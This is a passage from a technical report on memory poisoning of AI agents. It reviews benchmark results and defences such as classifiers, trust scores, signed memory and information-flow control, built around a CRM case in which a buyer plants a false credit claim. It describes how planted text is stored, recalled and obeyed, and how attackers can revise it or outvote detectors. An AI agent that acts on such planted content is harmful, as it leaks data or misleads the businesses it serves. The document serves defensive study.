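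The second and third are the most familiar from CRM work. An agent asked to log what matters for a sale has to choose what to record, and a call summary condenses a conversation.

The benchmark's six classes of attack use these channels. The "both" columns below multiply the two published rates.

| Planted content | OpenClaw: stored | Used later, if stored | Both | Hermes: stored | Used later, if stored | Both |
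|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Order that takes effect once the user agrees to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Claim repeated throughout the material | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| False fact, with no order | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
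| Harmful step in a reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

Multiplying is valid here because the researchers calculated the second rate only over cases in which storage had succeeded. For the second class, the calculation on Hermes is

0.7600 × 0.9276 = 0.705

and on OpenClaw it is

0.6789 × 0.1379 = 0.094

Over the whole sequence of storage, recall and action, this attack succeeded more than seven times as often on Hermes as on OpenClaw, even though the two agents stored the planted content at about the same rate. Storage rates also don't reliably predict the outcome within a single agent. OpenClaw stored the second kind of content almost four times as often as a direct order, but the two had nearly the same final effect.

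The false fact, the closest match to the buyer's claim, reached a later answer in about 27% of cases on one agent and 0.5% on the other, so the supplier could not learn much about its own CRM from either figure.

The second rate still combines three steps. If OpenClaw stored a false fact but later answered correctly, it may have failed to retrieve the entry, or read it and ignored it. For email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers also put the planted content directly in the context and told the agent it came from an untrusted source. A CRM agent may get no such warning when it opens a lead.

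### Where attacks stopped in MemSecBench

MemSecBench measures recall and use separately. Its 310 cases cover programming and science, daily life, and office work. It tested all of them on 24 combinations of two agents (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5). One memory system was the agent's own. The others were Mem0, which saves pieces of text and searches them by meaning and keyword; a version of Mem0 that also links entries mentioning the same names; and A-MEM, which keeps linked notes.

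| Checkpoint | Share of all cases | Share of those that passed the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote to memory | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| The malicious content was in memory | 84.2% | 92% |
| A later task recalled it | 76.1% | 90% |
| The agent based its work on it | 53.7% | 71% |
| It had the harmful effect outside the agent | 50.3% | 94% |

The final column is calculated from the published averages. Most planted content was stored and recalled. Attacks failed most often when the agent had to decide whether to use the content, but about seven in ten still got through. Once an agent had based its work on the content, harm usually followed.

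Chen and colleagues counted the last step only if there was a record of it in a simulated outside service, such as a message the agent had sent. The agent's claim that it had sent something was not enough. In one case, the planted rule told a home assistant to share device faults, camera details and a network overview with a repair company without asking again. When the homeowner later requested an ordinary maintenance summary, the agent sent the details to the simulated company in all four combinations that the researchers examined closely.

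These rates are probably higher than an outsider would achieve against a CRM. In 135 of the 310 cases, the malicious content arrived in the user's own conversation, where an agent has good reason to obey it. Only 54 cases used outside content such as web pages and emails. At least one task also told the agent to save the exception the attacker had planted. The researchers wrote the later tasks so that the stored content would be relevant. They ran each case once per combination, and their judging model agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

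One example in the paper resembles the supplier's situation. A document from a new vendor describes a temporary payment procedure, valid until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the end date, and in July it pays an invoice to an obsolete account. The document could have been true when the vendor wrote it, and it became harmful only because the agent stored the details without the end date.

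MemSecBench also tests removal. Agents removed the malicious content while keeping the other required memories in 56.1% of the poisoned cases.

### MemoryDojo and the long run

A CRM record may influence many tasks after the first. MemoryDojo plants text once in a tool's output, then gives the agent a series of ordinary tasks. It has 155 series, built from AgentDojo's office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Every session starts with an empty context, so the planted text can return only through memory. MemoryDojo tested five memory systems. The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna on series whose tasks all came from one field of work.

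| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved, share of later tasks | Obeyed, share of later tasks | Series with at least one obeyed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Graphiti stored the planted text almost every time but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. It stores the full text of each session along with facts it extracts about people and things, but its search returns only the facts. In one banking series, the full text contained the planted instruction word for word, but the retrieved facts omitted it. A company would therefore overestimate the danger if it inspected only the store, though search results alone could miss text that a different search might return.

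The last two columns show that with A-MEM, the agent obeyed the planted text in about one later task in five, but nearly half of all series included at least one such task. A single instance may be enough to cause harm if it sends a payment to the wrong account. With Letta, the two figures are close together, which suggests that the planted text affected most later tasks in a few series and none in the rest. Letta includes a small block of core memory in every context, so the agent sees any text stored there without having to search for it.

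The same design made the effect last. In task series that mixed several fields of work, the agent followed the planted text less often over time in four of the systems. With Letta, the rate stayed at about 15%, including on tasks more than 30 places after the text arrived.

Yang and colleagues also started some series with a memory full of harmless conversations, about 48 on average. Memora then retrieved the planted text in 44.2% of later tasks, down from 74.4% in the same tasks without that history, and Letta in 7.9%, down from 55.7%. Letta's agent no longer acted on the text. Memora's did so in only 5.3% of tasks, but that still affected 45.2% of the series. Existing harmless records therefore weaken the attack, as they did in the re-test of MINJA, but a low rate per task can still add up over long use.

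#### Planted text that arrives through a link

In one series, Memora's search returned 12 facts, none of which contained the planted text. The system then followed links from those facts to their source sessions and added seven sessions to the context, including one that contained the planted text.

A filter that examined only the search results would have found nothing. CRM accounts are also linked to contacts, cases and opportunities. If a sales agent opens the supplier's account for the buyer and the software also loads related cases, a planted case unrelated to the request could reach the model.

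#### Copies written after the first

Later sessions sometimes wrote new entries containing the planted text or changed the entries created when it arrived. Depending on the memory system, 18% to 40% of the later tasks in which the planted text came back included at least one of these newer copies.

This bears on the feedback loops that the previous experiments only partly covered. To prevent automatic recopying, the test software did not save retrieved memories with the record of each session, so the new copies had to come from something the agent did or wrote while working. The researchers did not calculate how many new entries each old one produced, so it is unclear whether the copies would have kept multiplying.

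### Effects that appear only later

A test that ends with the first session can miss an attack or rank two attacks in the wrong order. In MemoryDojo, a second model repeatedly revised the planted text to make it work better with each memory system. On Mem0, the revisions lowered the share of series in which the agent obeyed immediately from 21.0% to 9.7%, but raised the share in which it obeyed in later tasks from 7.9% to 21.0%.

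The harness study shows the same gap. Huang, Zhang and Jia tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on two DeepSeek models and one Qwen model. They created 360 documents, each containing an ordinary quiz question and a request to remember a harmful rule. One rule was to invite an extra person to every new calendar event. In a later session, they gave the agent a routine task to which the rule applied.

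| Average over three models | OpenClaw | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Rule stored | 73.7% | 66.9% |
| Data leaked in a later session | 55.5% | 81.7% |

With the Qwen model, Claude Code leaked data in 6.4% of the sessions in which it read the document, but in 70.0% of the later sessions. The rule applied to the later task but not to a quiz question.

The two rows of the table are harder to combine than MPBench's. Claude Code's second rate is higher than its first, which would be impossible if both were shares of all attempts, because a rule that was never stored cannot cause a leak later. The later tests therefore probably began with the rule already in memory. But the paper defines the second rate only as a share of all later tests, so multiplying the two rates would require assuming that they did.

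OpenClaw also stored the rule more often from plain-text documents (99.4%) than from PDFs (67.2%) or images (54.5%). The researchers suggest this is because plain text enters the context directly, while the other formats pass through a tool whose output the agent is more likely to treat as untrusted. The comments box on a web form produces plain text, but a CRM agent normally reads it through a tool.

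The agents often kept following the stored rules after doing other work. After five harmless tasks, Claude Code followed the calendar rule in 93.3% of tests, compared with 96.7% at the start. The rates for other rules fell further. OpenClaw's rate for the email rule dropped from 36.7% to 10.0%, and Claude Code's rate for the form rule dropped from 86.7% to 50.0%. Five tasks is a short period for a sales department, so these results are weak evidence of what happens after several months.

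A University of Calgary study examined timing in 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks. One of the researchers describes it in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. The attacks poisoned a chain of steps, rewrote a policy, waited for a trigger, or gradually shifted the agent's behaviour. The last two types could pass a check of each step because their effects appeared only in later interactions. The article gives no success rates, so it supports the claim that effects can be delayed, but not any estimate of how often this happens.

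The supplier's false claim could go unnoticed in the same way. Someone testing the agent on the day it writes the account note would see an accurate summary of what the buyer said, but the harm comes weeks later, when an invoice falls due.

### How much depends on the memory and how much on the model

Dash and colleagues conclude that agents that write and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit. Hermes has a more permissive rule than OpenClaw about what to save, and it condenses its memory after 2,200 characters. It also loads its memory into the system instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model triggers a search. Both agents used the same model, so the difference between them cannot be due to the model.

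That comparison covers only two agents, though, and MemSecBench does not show the same gap. With their own memory systems and averaged over three models, OpenClaw stored the malicious content in 83% of cases and Hermes in 78%, and the complete attack worked in 52% and 53% of cases, respectively. This may be because some of MemSecBench's tasks tell the agent to save something or search its memory, which removes much of a cautious agent's advantage. Newer versions of the software and different models may also have contributed.

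The two benchmarks that cover several memory systems and several models allow a rougher comparison. The ranges below come from averaging the published results for each model across all memory systems, and for each memory system across all models.

| | Range between models | Range between memory systems |
|---|---|---|
| MemSecBench: completed attacks | 39.8% to 58.1% | 48.8% to 52.8% |
| MemoryDojo: later tasks in which the agent obeyed (revised text) | 16.0% to 30.1% | 3.7% to 37.2% |

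Results depended more on the model than on the memory system in MemSecBench, while the reverse was true in MemoryDojo. MemSecBench follows each planted memory with a task chosen to make it relevant, so nearly every memory system retrieves it and the outcome depends largely on what the model does with it. MemoryDojo draws its later tasks from a general collection, so memory systems that retrieve selectively have more chances to omit the planted text.

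The choice of model also affects whether malicious content is stored. In MemSecBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro stored it in 95% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 82%, though GPT-5.5 was slightly more likely to act on what it had stored. The memory system can also affect whether the agent acts on planted text, because it determines how the text appears in the context. In MemoryDojo, Letta retrieved the text in every later task when it ran on GLM-5.3-Flash, but the agent obeyed in only 15.1% of them. On GPT-5.6-Luna, Letta retrieved the text in 72.2% of tasks and the agent obeyed in 46.3%. The researchers had revised the text specifically for Luna, which may account for part of the difference.

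In MemSecBench, no memory system was safest with every agent and model. Replacing OpenClaw's own memory with Mem0 reduced completed attacks with all three models, but the same change on Hermes with MiniMax-M3 raised the rate of completed attacks from 34.8% to 48.7%. A company would therefore need to test the combination of agent, model and memory system it intends to use.

Retrieval is likely to be the weakest of these barriers in a CRM. Apart from Letta's core memory, the systems in MemoryDojo generally returned planted text only if it matched the task in meaning or wording, or was linked to something that did. A database query has no such filter, so most of the protection depends on storage and the model's judgement.

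### What the CRM benchmarks measure

MPBench, MemSecBench, MemoryDojo and the harness study test personal assistants, programming agents or general memory systems. The closest cases to a CRM are the 111 in MemSecBench that concern policies and procedures shared by several people, but MemSecBench does not report separate results for them.

The CRM benchmarks do not measure whether injected text persists from one conversation to the next. *CRMArena-Pro* measures how well agents answer questions about company records, but its agents cannot change those records. CRM-Agent-Bench lets agents change records, and some of its tasks involve adversarial requests. Its checks can detect a prohibited action, a change to a protected record, or the use of another customer's details. On tasks with such prohibitions, Banerjee and colleagues found that systems respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials,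 but both respected them and completed the permitted work in only 66.8%. The benchmark resets the CRM before every trial, so these figures cover only an agent's conduct within one conversation.

None of the benchmarks discussed here plants text in a writable CRM and measures how later sessions use what the agent wrote. CRM-Agent-Bench has most of the parts for such a test. Its developers can add records to a task's starting data, so they could include a lead with a false credit claim. They would then need to keep the CRM as the first agent left it, start a second session with a routine request, and compare the resulting credit terms with those in the finance department's records.

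Until someone runs that test, the supplier can use the existing figures to see which steps deserve attention, but not to estimate its own risk. In MPBench, the rate for a false fact was more than fifty times higher in one agent than in another with the same model. A CRM adds further differences, including fixed fields, shared records and employees who may notice a mistake.

### Evidence from real use

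The clearest evidence of attempts outside research comes from companies promoting themselves. On 10 February, Microsoft (2026) described what it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A company creates a link that opens an AI assistant with a prefilled request, which can tell the assistant to remember the company or recommend it in future. Microsoft observed attempts aimed at several assistants.

Unlike a planted lead, these attempts require the user to click on a link, and the text then arrives as the user's own request. According to Microsoft, how well these attempts work varies between assistants and has changed as memory features and protections have developed. An observed link shows only that somebody tried to get content stored, not that the assistant kept it, retrieved it, or gave anyone a biased recommendation.

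A buyer who plants text in a CRM to get better payment terms has a motive similar to that of a company that wants more recommendations. Neither needs to steal data or break into anything, and both may see the text as ordinary persuasion.

Attackers do not yet seem to use memory poisoning widely. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, said in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that most demonstrations still come from security researchers. He expects attackers to adopt the technique because it lets them quietly keep their influence over a system without keeping a malicious program running.

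He also pointed out that such an attack may involve no malware, stolen password or compromised account for conventional security tools to detect. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that the technique is rare.

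## Checking content before it is stored or used

If memory poisoning leaves no malware or stolen password to find, a defender has to examine the text. The supplier could check it when a web form arrives, when the agent writes to a record, or when a later session retrieves that record.

### Intake, write and retrieval

| Where the check takes place | Text to examine | What else the check may know | What it lacks |
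|---|---|---|---|
| Intake form | The buyer's own words | That they came from a public form, and when | How anyone will use them |
| Write to the store | The agent's note | The agent's task and what it had read, if the software passes this on | Later requests |
| Retrieval into context | The selected records | The current request and the other records | Often, who first made a claim |

At intake, the supplier can tell that the claim about 60-day credit came from outside, but not whether it will be used in a sales briefing or in a decision about a late-payment fee. When a support agent later retrieves the account note, the decision is clear, but the note no longer mentions the web form. A check on the agent's writes would happen between intake and retrieval, but it would miss the lead because the website creates that record.

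*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that planting malicious content looks like a normal write and using it looks like a normal read. No single session contains evidence of both, so the survey calls for audits that span sessions.

### Classifiers for injected instructions

Salesforce's *Prompt Injection Detection* explains how the company built the classifier it uses, a model trained to label text as either harmless or prompt injection.

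1. The team listed the types of attack relevant to a CRM, including role-play, attempts to override system rules, and requests for private data.
2. It collected public examples and CRM prompts, had people label them, and generated more examples of the rarer types.
3. It trained the classifier, attacked it with an automated tool, and retrained it on what it had learned.
4. In use, the classifier gives each user prompt a label and a probability, so the software can intervene before the prompt reaches an agent.

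Salesforce gives no detection or false-alarm rates for the classifier. It describes the classifier as scoring users' prompts, but in ForcedLeak the employee's prompt was harmless and the hostile text was in a lead. It is unclear from the description whether the classifier also examines retrieved records.

Dash and colleagues measured how well four existing defences against prompt injection detect memory poisoning. They tested the defences on attacks from MPBench, their benchmark for planted memories, and on harmless examples to count false alarms. In the table, "strong signal" means that the text contains something recognisable, such as an order to remember, while "weak signal" covers content that resembles ordinary information, including false facts. PromptArmor here is a research method that shares its name with the security company mentioned earlier.

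| Defence | All attacks detected | Strong signal | Weak signal | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.7% | 48.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.0% | 72.8% | 43.3% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.6% | 74.5% | 42.3% | 2.7% |

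PromptArmor did best without changes, but it uses a large language model with 70 billion parameters, and adapting it to memory poisoning made it slightly worse. Retraining PIGuard more than doubled its detection of weak-signal attacks but also caused many more false alarms. At these rates, if the supplier received 1,000 leads and ten contained planted false statements, the original PIGuard would catch about two of the ten and wrongly flag three honest leads. The retrained version would catch about five and wrongly flag 53 honest leads.

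Even these rates may be too optimistic for the credit claim. One false fact in the benchmark is that entering a password on an outside website is normal procedure. A cautious model might flag that as suspicious even without an instruction. The buyer's comment contains no suspicious address and no instruction for a detector to flag.

Sharma obtained a similar result with a simple filter that checked for forbidden words, unusual wording and entries unlike the rest of the memory. The filter reduced attack success rates only from 93–100% to 87–100%. It stopped none of the planted text that read like fluent company policy.

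Sharma also argues mathematically that no fixed filter can guarantee protection at retrieval if it judges only the question and the entry's content, because an attacker can always write something relevant and fluent that contains a false claim. The proof is narrower than this conclusion. It assumes a filter with a threshold for qualities such as relevance, so it doesn't cover a filter that rejects everything. Such a filter would be useless, though, and the argument does apply to the credit claim.

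### Risk scores for memory entries

In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan proposes scoring each new memory before the agent stores it. Faizan works at Forcepoint, the security company behind the earlier travel assistant scenario. The system keeps each memory with its source, its date and whether a user has confirmed it, then adds points for signs of danger. Depending on the total, it rejects the memory, quarantines it, asks the user to confirm it, or marks it as untrusted.

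The table shows how these rules apply to the buyer's lead and to the account note that the agent later wrote. The assumptions are that the software scores the whole lead, including the buyer's contact details, and that it treats credit terms as payment instructions.

| Signal | Points | Buyer's lead | Agent's account note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source reputation | No value given | High risk: public form | Low risk: the company's own CRM |
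| Request to remember or always do something | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| New outside contact or company | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Contradiction with an existing memory | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive category, such as payment or banking details | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total without source reputation | | 50 | 20 |

The lead scores higher than the note even though both contain the same claim, so an agent can lower a claim's score by rewriting it, unless the software keeps the web form as the note's source. The lead's 50 points also do little to distinguish a false claim from a true one. Every new customer is a new contact, so a new buyer would get the same score even if finance had really approved their credit.

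The contradiction signal is the most promising, but it works only if the agent's memory already holds a conflicting fact. If the memory held the supplier's standard terms of 30 days for new customers, the claim would gain another 40 points and the software would ask someone to confirm it. That person would have to check with finance, because the representative who took the call has already seen the claim in the briefing and may approve it.

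Faizan calls the accompanying program a proof of concept. It runs one invented attack and blocks it, using simpler rules than the article proposes. It does not measure how often the method would catch real attacks or delay legitimate entries.

### Trust scores that decay

When Sunil and colleagues re-tested MINJA, the attack on shared memory, they also tried a defence that gives each candidate memory a trust score from 0 to 1. A high score means the content appears safe.

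1. A guard agent, running on the same model as the main agent, judges whether the main agent's output is safe and relevant.
2. The software adjusts the score by checking the answer, looking for dangerous code and known attack wording, and optionally running the code again in isolation.
3. It stores only entries with a sufficiently high score.
4. At retrieval, it lowers the score according to the entry's age, drops entries below a threshold, and favours those that are both relevant and trusted.

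The team tested this with 101 poisoned questions about hospital patients. In the run with GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate memories reached the scoring step and the defence rejected all of them, including harmless ones. This kept false content out of the memory but also prevented the agent from learning anything.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score of 1. Of these 82, 54 were poisoned, and a retrieval threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of them. The model had rated well-phrased false statements as trustworthy, and every later step relied on those ratings.

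Lowering trust with age can also favour a recent false record over an older true one. Suppose trust halves every 90 days. If finance refused the credit in an email 180 days ago, that email's trust score has fallen from 1 to 0.25, while a false account note from a week ago has only dropped from 0.8 to 0.76. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent would read the note and never see the refusal. Age is a reasonable sign that a phone number may be out of date, but a credit decision stands until finance changes it.

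### Comparing retrieved entries

In *A-MemGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that a planted memory often looks harmless until an agent applies it to a particular request. They cite an earlier benchmark in which language-model detectors missed 66% of poisoned entries. Their defence therefore examines what each retrieved memory would lead the agent to conclude.

1. The agent retrieves several memories, four in the main tests.
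2. For each memory separately, the model explains how it bears on the request.
3. The software reduces each explanation to a chain of things and the relations between them.
4. It compares the chains and drops any memory whose chain differs too much from the rest.
5. It saves the rejected chain as a "lesson". If the agent's next plan resembles a saved lesson, the agent has to revise the plan.

The paper reports that its defence cut attack success by over 95%, but that figure does not apply to completed attacks in every test. In one experiment, an attacker had put malicious records directly into the memory of an agent that handles medical records. The table shows the results before and after the defence was applied, for two models, each with two search methods.

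| Model and search method | Attack success at retrieval | Attack success at the end of the task | Accuracy on normal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 83.0% → 71.3% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 62.5% → 63.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 12.8% | 76.6% → 75.1% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% → 0% | 100% → 6.4% | 48.9% → 39.2% |

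The improvement by the end of the task was smaller for an agent that answered general-knowledge questions. In the case with the least improvement, attack success fell from 48.1% to 42.9%. Against an attack modelled on MINJA, in which the agent writes the false memories itself, attack success fell from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama.

The defence lowered accuracy on normal medical tasks by up to 12 percentage points, although in two of the four set-ups accuracy hardly changed or rose slightly. The alternatives generally did worse. For example, a small trained classifier reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 83.0% to 19.1% in the first set-up and left the attack's final success rate at 100%.

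Retrieving eight memories instead of two reduced the share of attacks that succeeded by the end of the task from 42.1% to 4.3%. In the re-test of MINJA, by contrast, retrieving more records made an undefended agent more vulnerable. Comparing more records helps only when most of the additional ones are correct. Wei and colleagues assume they are, because their attacker controls only a small fraction of the memory.

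### Agreement between copies from one source

Copies of one claim should count as one record, but a majority vote counts each copy separately. If three independent sources are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority of them is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If two of the sources instead copy the third, the majority is wrong 10% of the time.

Suppose the support agent retrieves four records about the buyer's late-payment fee: the lead, the call summary, the account note, and an email in which finance refused the credit. The first three suggest cancelling the fee. A-MemGuard would probably treat the email as the outlier, drop it, and save the email's correct reasoning as a mistake to avoid. If the agent retrieved only one record, A-MemGuard would have nothing to compare it with.

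In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) defeated A-MemGuard in tests by making planted entries the majority. Their own check on memory writes raised no false alarms on 326 harmless entries.

Counting records by origin would prevent overcounting in the supplier's case, because the lead, the summary and the note would count as one source. But the software can do this only if it has kept their provenance. The finance email and the buyer's claim would then count equally, so someone would still have to decide that finance has authority over credit.

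In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das check the data stored with each entry, such as who wrote it, when, and in what circumstances, for signs that entries share an origin. A language model checks only the unclear groups of entries. When judging entries one at a time, Llama 3.1 70B found 31% of the planted ones and a smaller Mistral model found none. The check on authors and timing found at least 93% in both cases. The researchers put the complete system's false-alarm rate at no more than about 8.2%.

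That method is suited to catching an attacker who uses a few accounts to plant many entries in a short time. In a CRM, one agent may write most of the notes, including dozens every morning after the overnight leads come in. Legitimate records would then also share an author and a time, so the supplier would need to test the false-alarm rate on its own data.

### What SMSR guarantees

Sharma's defence, SMSR (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval), gives a mathematical limit on how often an attack can succeed. It has two parts.

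The first part uses a secret key to add a digital signature to every legitimate write. At retrieval, the software ignores entries without a valid signature. In the tests, this cut the success rate of attacks that bypassed the normal write process from at least 93% to zero, with no loss of usefulness. Signatures don't block the credit note, because the agent signs it like any other note.

The second part limits the influence of false entries that do have valid signatures.

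1. The software retrieves the 20 signed entries closest to the question.
2. It picks five at random and asks the model to answer using only those.
3. It repeats the second step until it has five answers, each from a new random sample.
4. A judging model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither.
5. The most common label wins, and the software returns an answer with that label.

Let *m* be the number of retrieved entries, *k* the number in each sample, and *t* the number of planted entries among the *m*. Let C(*a*, *b*) be the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The chance that a sample contains at least one planted entry is

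*p* = 1 − C(*m* − *t*, *k*) ÷ C(*m*, *k*)

With one planted entry among 20 and samples of five, *p* is 25%. The proof assumes the worst case, in which every sample with a planted entry produces the attacker's answer. The attacker then needs at least three of the five samples, so the chance of a malicious result is at most

δ = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

| Planted entries among 20 | Chance that a sample contains one | Guaranteed limit on attack success | Measured attack success |
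|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 45% | 40.2% | Not tested |
| 3 | 60% | 68.4% | Not tested |

The measured rate comes from 450 trials. SMSR cut attack success from 65.3% to 5.3% in the test described earlier, where an attacker got the agent to write the false entry itself.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker doesn't know the key, every write goes through the signing process, no more than *t* of the retrieved entries are planted, and the judging model labels answers correctly. Each of Sharma's test questions came with a known correct answer and a known false one, but a judge assessing the buyer's credit would have neither unless finance supplied the facts.

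A vote that counts exact wording instead of labels can select a false answer even when most of the answers are not false. Planted entries tend to produce the same false answer each time, while a model without the information produces many different wordings of "I don't know." Two identical false answers can then beat three differently worded "I don't know" answers. In one small test, attacks succeeded 93.3% of the time when the software counted exact wording and 13.3% when it counted labels.

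The defence needs ten model calls per question, five for answers and five for judgements, instead of one. With the defence, the share of normal questions answered correctly fell from 90% to 85%. Sharma considers the extra calls cheap compared with a bad business decision and estimates that running them in parallel would only double the waiting time.

The limit also applies to only one question at a time. At the measured rate of 8%, an agent that answered ten separate questions affected by the planted entry would have about a 57% chance of giving the false answer at least once. To keep the limit near 10% per question, the supplier would need about 19 retrieved entries for every planted one, or 57 if three are planted.

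A new buyer's account does not have that many. The buyer submitted one form, but the claim now appears in the lead, the call summary and the account note, so *t* is already three. If the CRM holds only six records about the buyer, every sample of five contains at least two copies of the claim. *p* is then 100%, and so is the limit, so there is no guarantee. Adding 50 records about other customers would improve the calculated limit but would not give the agent any information about this buyer's credit.

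Sharma also tested a simplified form of A-MemGuard, in which the model answers once with the memory and once without it. If the answers differ, the software uses the one without memory. Attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for SMSR under the same conditions, but the simplified method has no guaranteed limit on attack success. The planted answers concerned an invented company's policies, which the model could not know from training. The software would probably also reject true policies, and most of the facts in a CRM are ones a model can learn only by reading it.

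### Checking the credit claim against finance's records

The checks above examine the claim's wording, its age, or its agreement with other entries, so they cannot show whether finance approved the credit. Sunil and colleagues suggest comparing suspicious memories with a database of established facts that the agent cannot change. For the supplier, that database would be the finance department's list of credit decisions.

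Before the agent writes the account note, the software would identify a statement about credit, match the buyer to a customer in the finance system, and look up the approved terms. If it found no approval, it could block the note or change it to say that the buyer claims to have 60-day credit. The supplier could run the same comparison when a support agent retrieves the note, in case finance had changed the terms since.

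This check can also be wrong. Finance may have approved the credit under the buyer's parent company, or in an email that nobody has entered in the system yet. A model also has to recognise the claim, and "the usual two months to pay" is harder to match to a database field than "60-day credit". The comparison must use finance's original data, since a copy that the CRM agent can edit might contain the same false terms.

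The method covers only facts for which the supplier has an authoritative record, such as credit terms, prices, contract dates and past orders. If the buyer exaggerates next year's budget to get more attention from the sales team, finance has no record to check the figure against.

True records can still mislead an agent. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on memories built from past experiences. Changing which genuine experiences the agent kept, or the order in which it combined them, could cause it to make the wrong decision later. The defences tested gave only partial protection. At the supplier, an agent might keep three true notes about new customers who received 60-day credit and discard the notes about those finance refused. Each remaining note would match finance's records, but the agent could still conclude that new customers normally get 60 days to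 pay.

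## Limiting what poisoned context can do, and undoing it

Checks on text miss plausible false statements, so a company has to expect its agents to read some poisoned records. It can still restrict what an agent may do after reading one and keep enough history to repair the records the agent changes.

### Trust labels

Information-flow control tracks how data moves through a computer system. The software gives each piece of data a trust label, and anything made from that data inherits the label. A rule then blocks sensitive actions that untrusted data may have influenced.

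The simplest version has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. Combining labels (written ⊔) gives T only if every input is T:

T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U

U ⊔ U = U

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built this into FIDES, a Microsoft research system. It is hard to tell which parts of the context shaped a model's output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything the model read. If ℓ(*x*) is the label of *x*, then in the notation used earlier

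ℓ(output) = ℓ(*S*) ⊔ ℓ(*H*) ⊔ ℓ(*D*) ⊔ ℓ(*q*)

Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. The model takes no part in this check, so planted text cannot influence the result. FIDES has two basic policies:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to take it and the details of the action are trusted.
- Data may go only to people with permission to read it. For this, each piece of data has a second label that lists its permitted readers. Text derived from two files may go only to people who can read both.

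In the supplier's case, the buyer's lead is labeled U because it came from a public form. If the sales representative asks for a briefing and then tells the agent to raise the buyer's credit limit, the first policy blocks the change. This happens even though the buyer's comment looks ordinary and contains no instruction, because the label depends on the text's source, not its wording. The policy also blocks every other consequential action in that session, including those unrelated to the buyer's comment.

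### Hiding untrusted text from the planning model

CaMeL (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) and FIDES reduce this problem by dividing the work between two models, as Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the task and calls tools, while the other, the quarantined model, reads untrusted text but has no tools.

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a summary of three emails sent to a colleague.

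1. The planning model calls the tool that reads emails. The software stores the text in a variable, a named container, and shows the model only the name.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarise the contents. The summary goes into a second variable.
3. The planning model calls the messaging tool and gives the name of the second variable as the message. The software inserts the text.

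The tool and the recipient come from the user's request, so an instruction in one of the emails cannot change either. The instruction can still spoil the summary, for instance by making the quarantined model return an empty one.

Some tasks require the agent to read something before it can decide what to do. CaMeL's planner writes the plan as code, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states that this plan cannot depend on what the tools return during the task. FIDES is more flexible because its planning model can open a variable, which makes the context untrusted, or ask the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A company may decide to trust a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text because it is too short to contain an instruction.

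That exception would not be safe for the credit claim. If the planning model sends a query about whether the buyer has 60-day credit, the quarantined model reads the lead and returns "yes", which is enough to pass on the false claim.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. The last four columns show the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

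| Agent | Successful attacks | Workplace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
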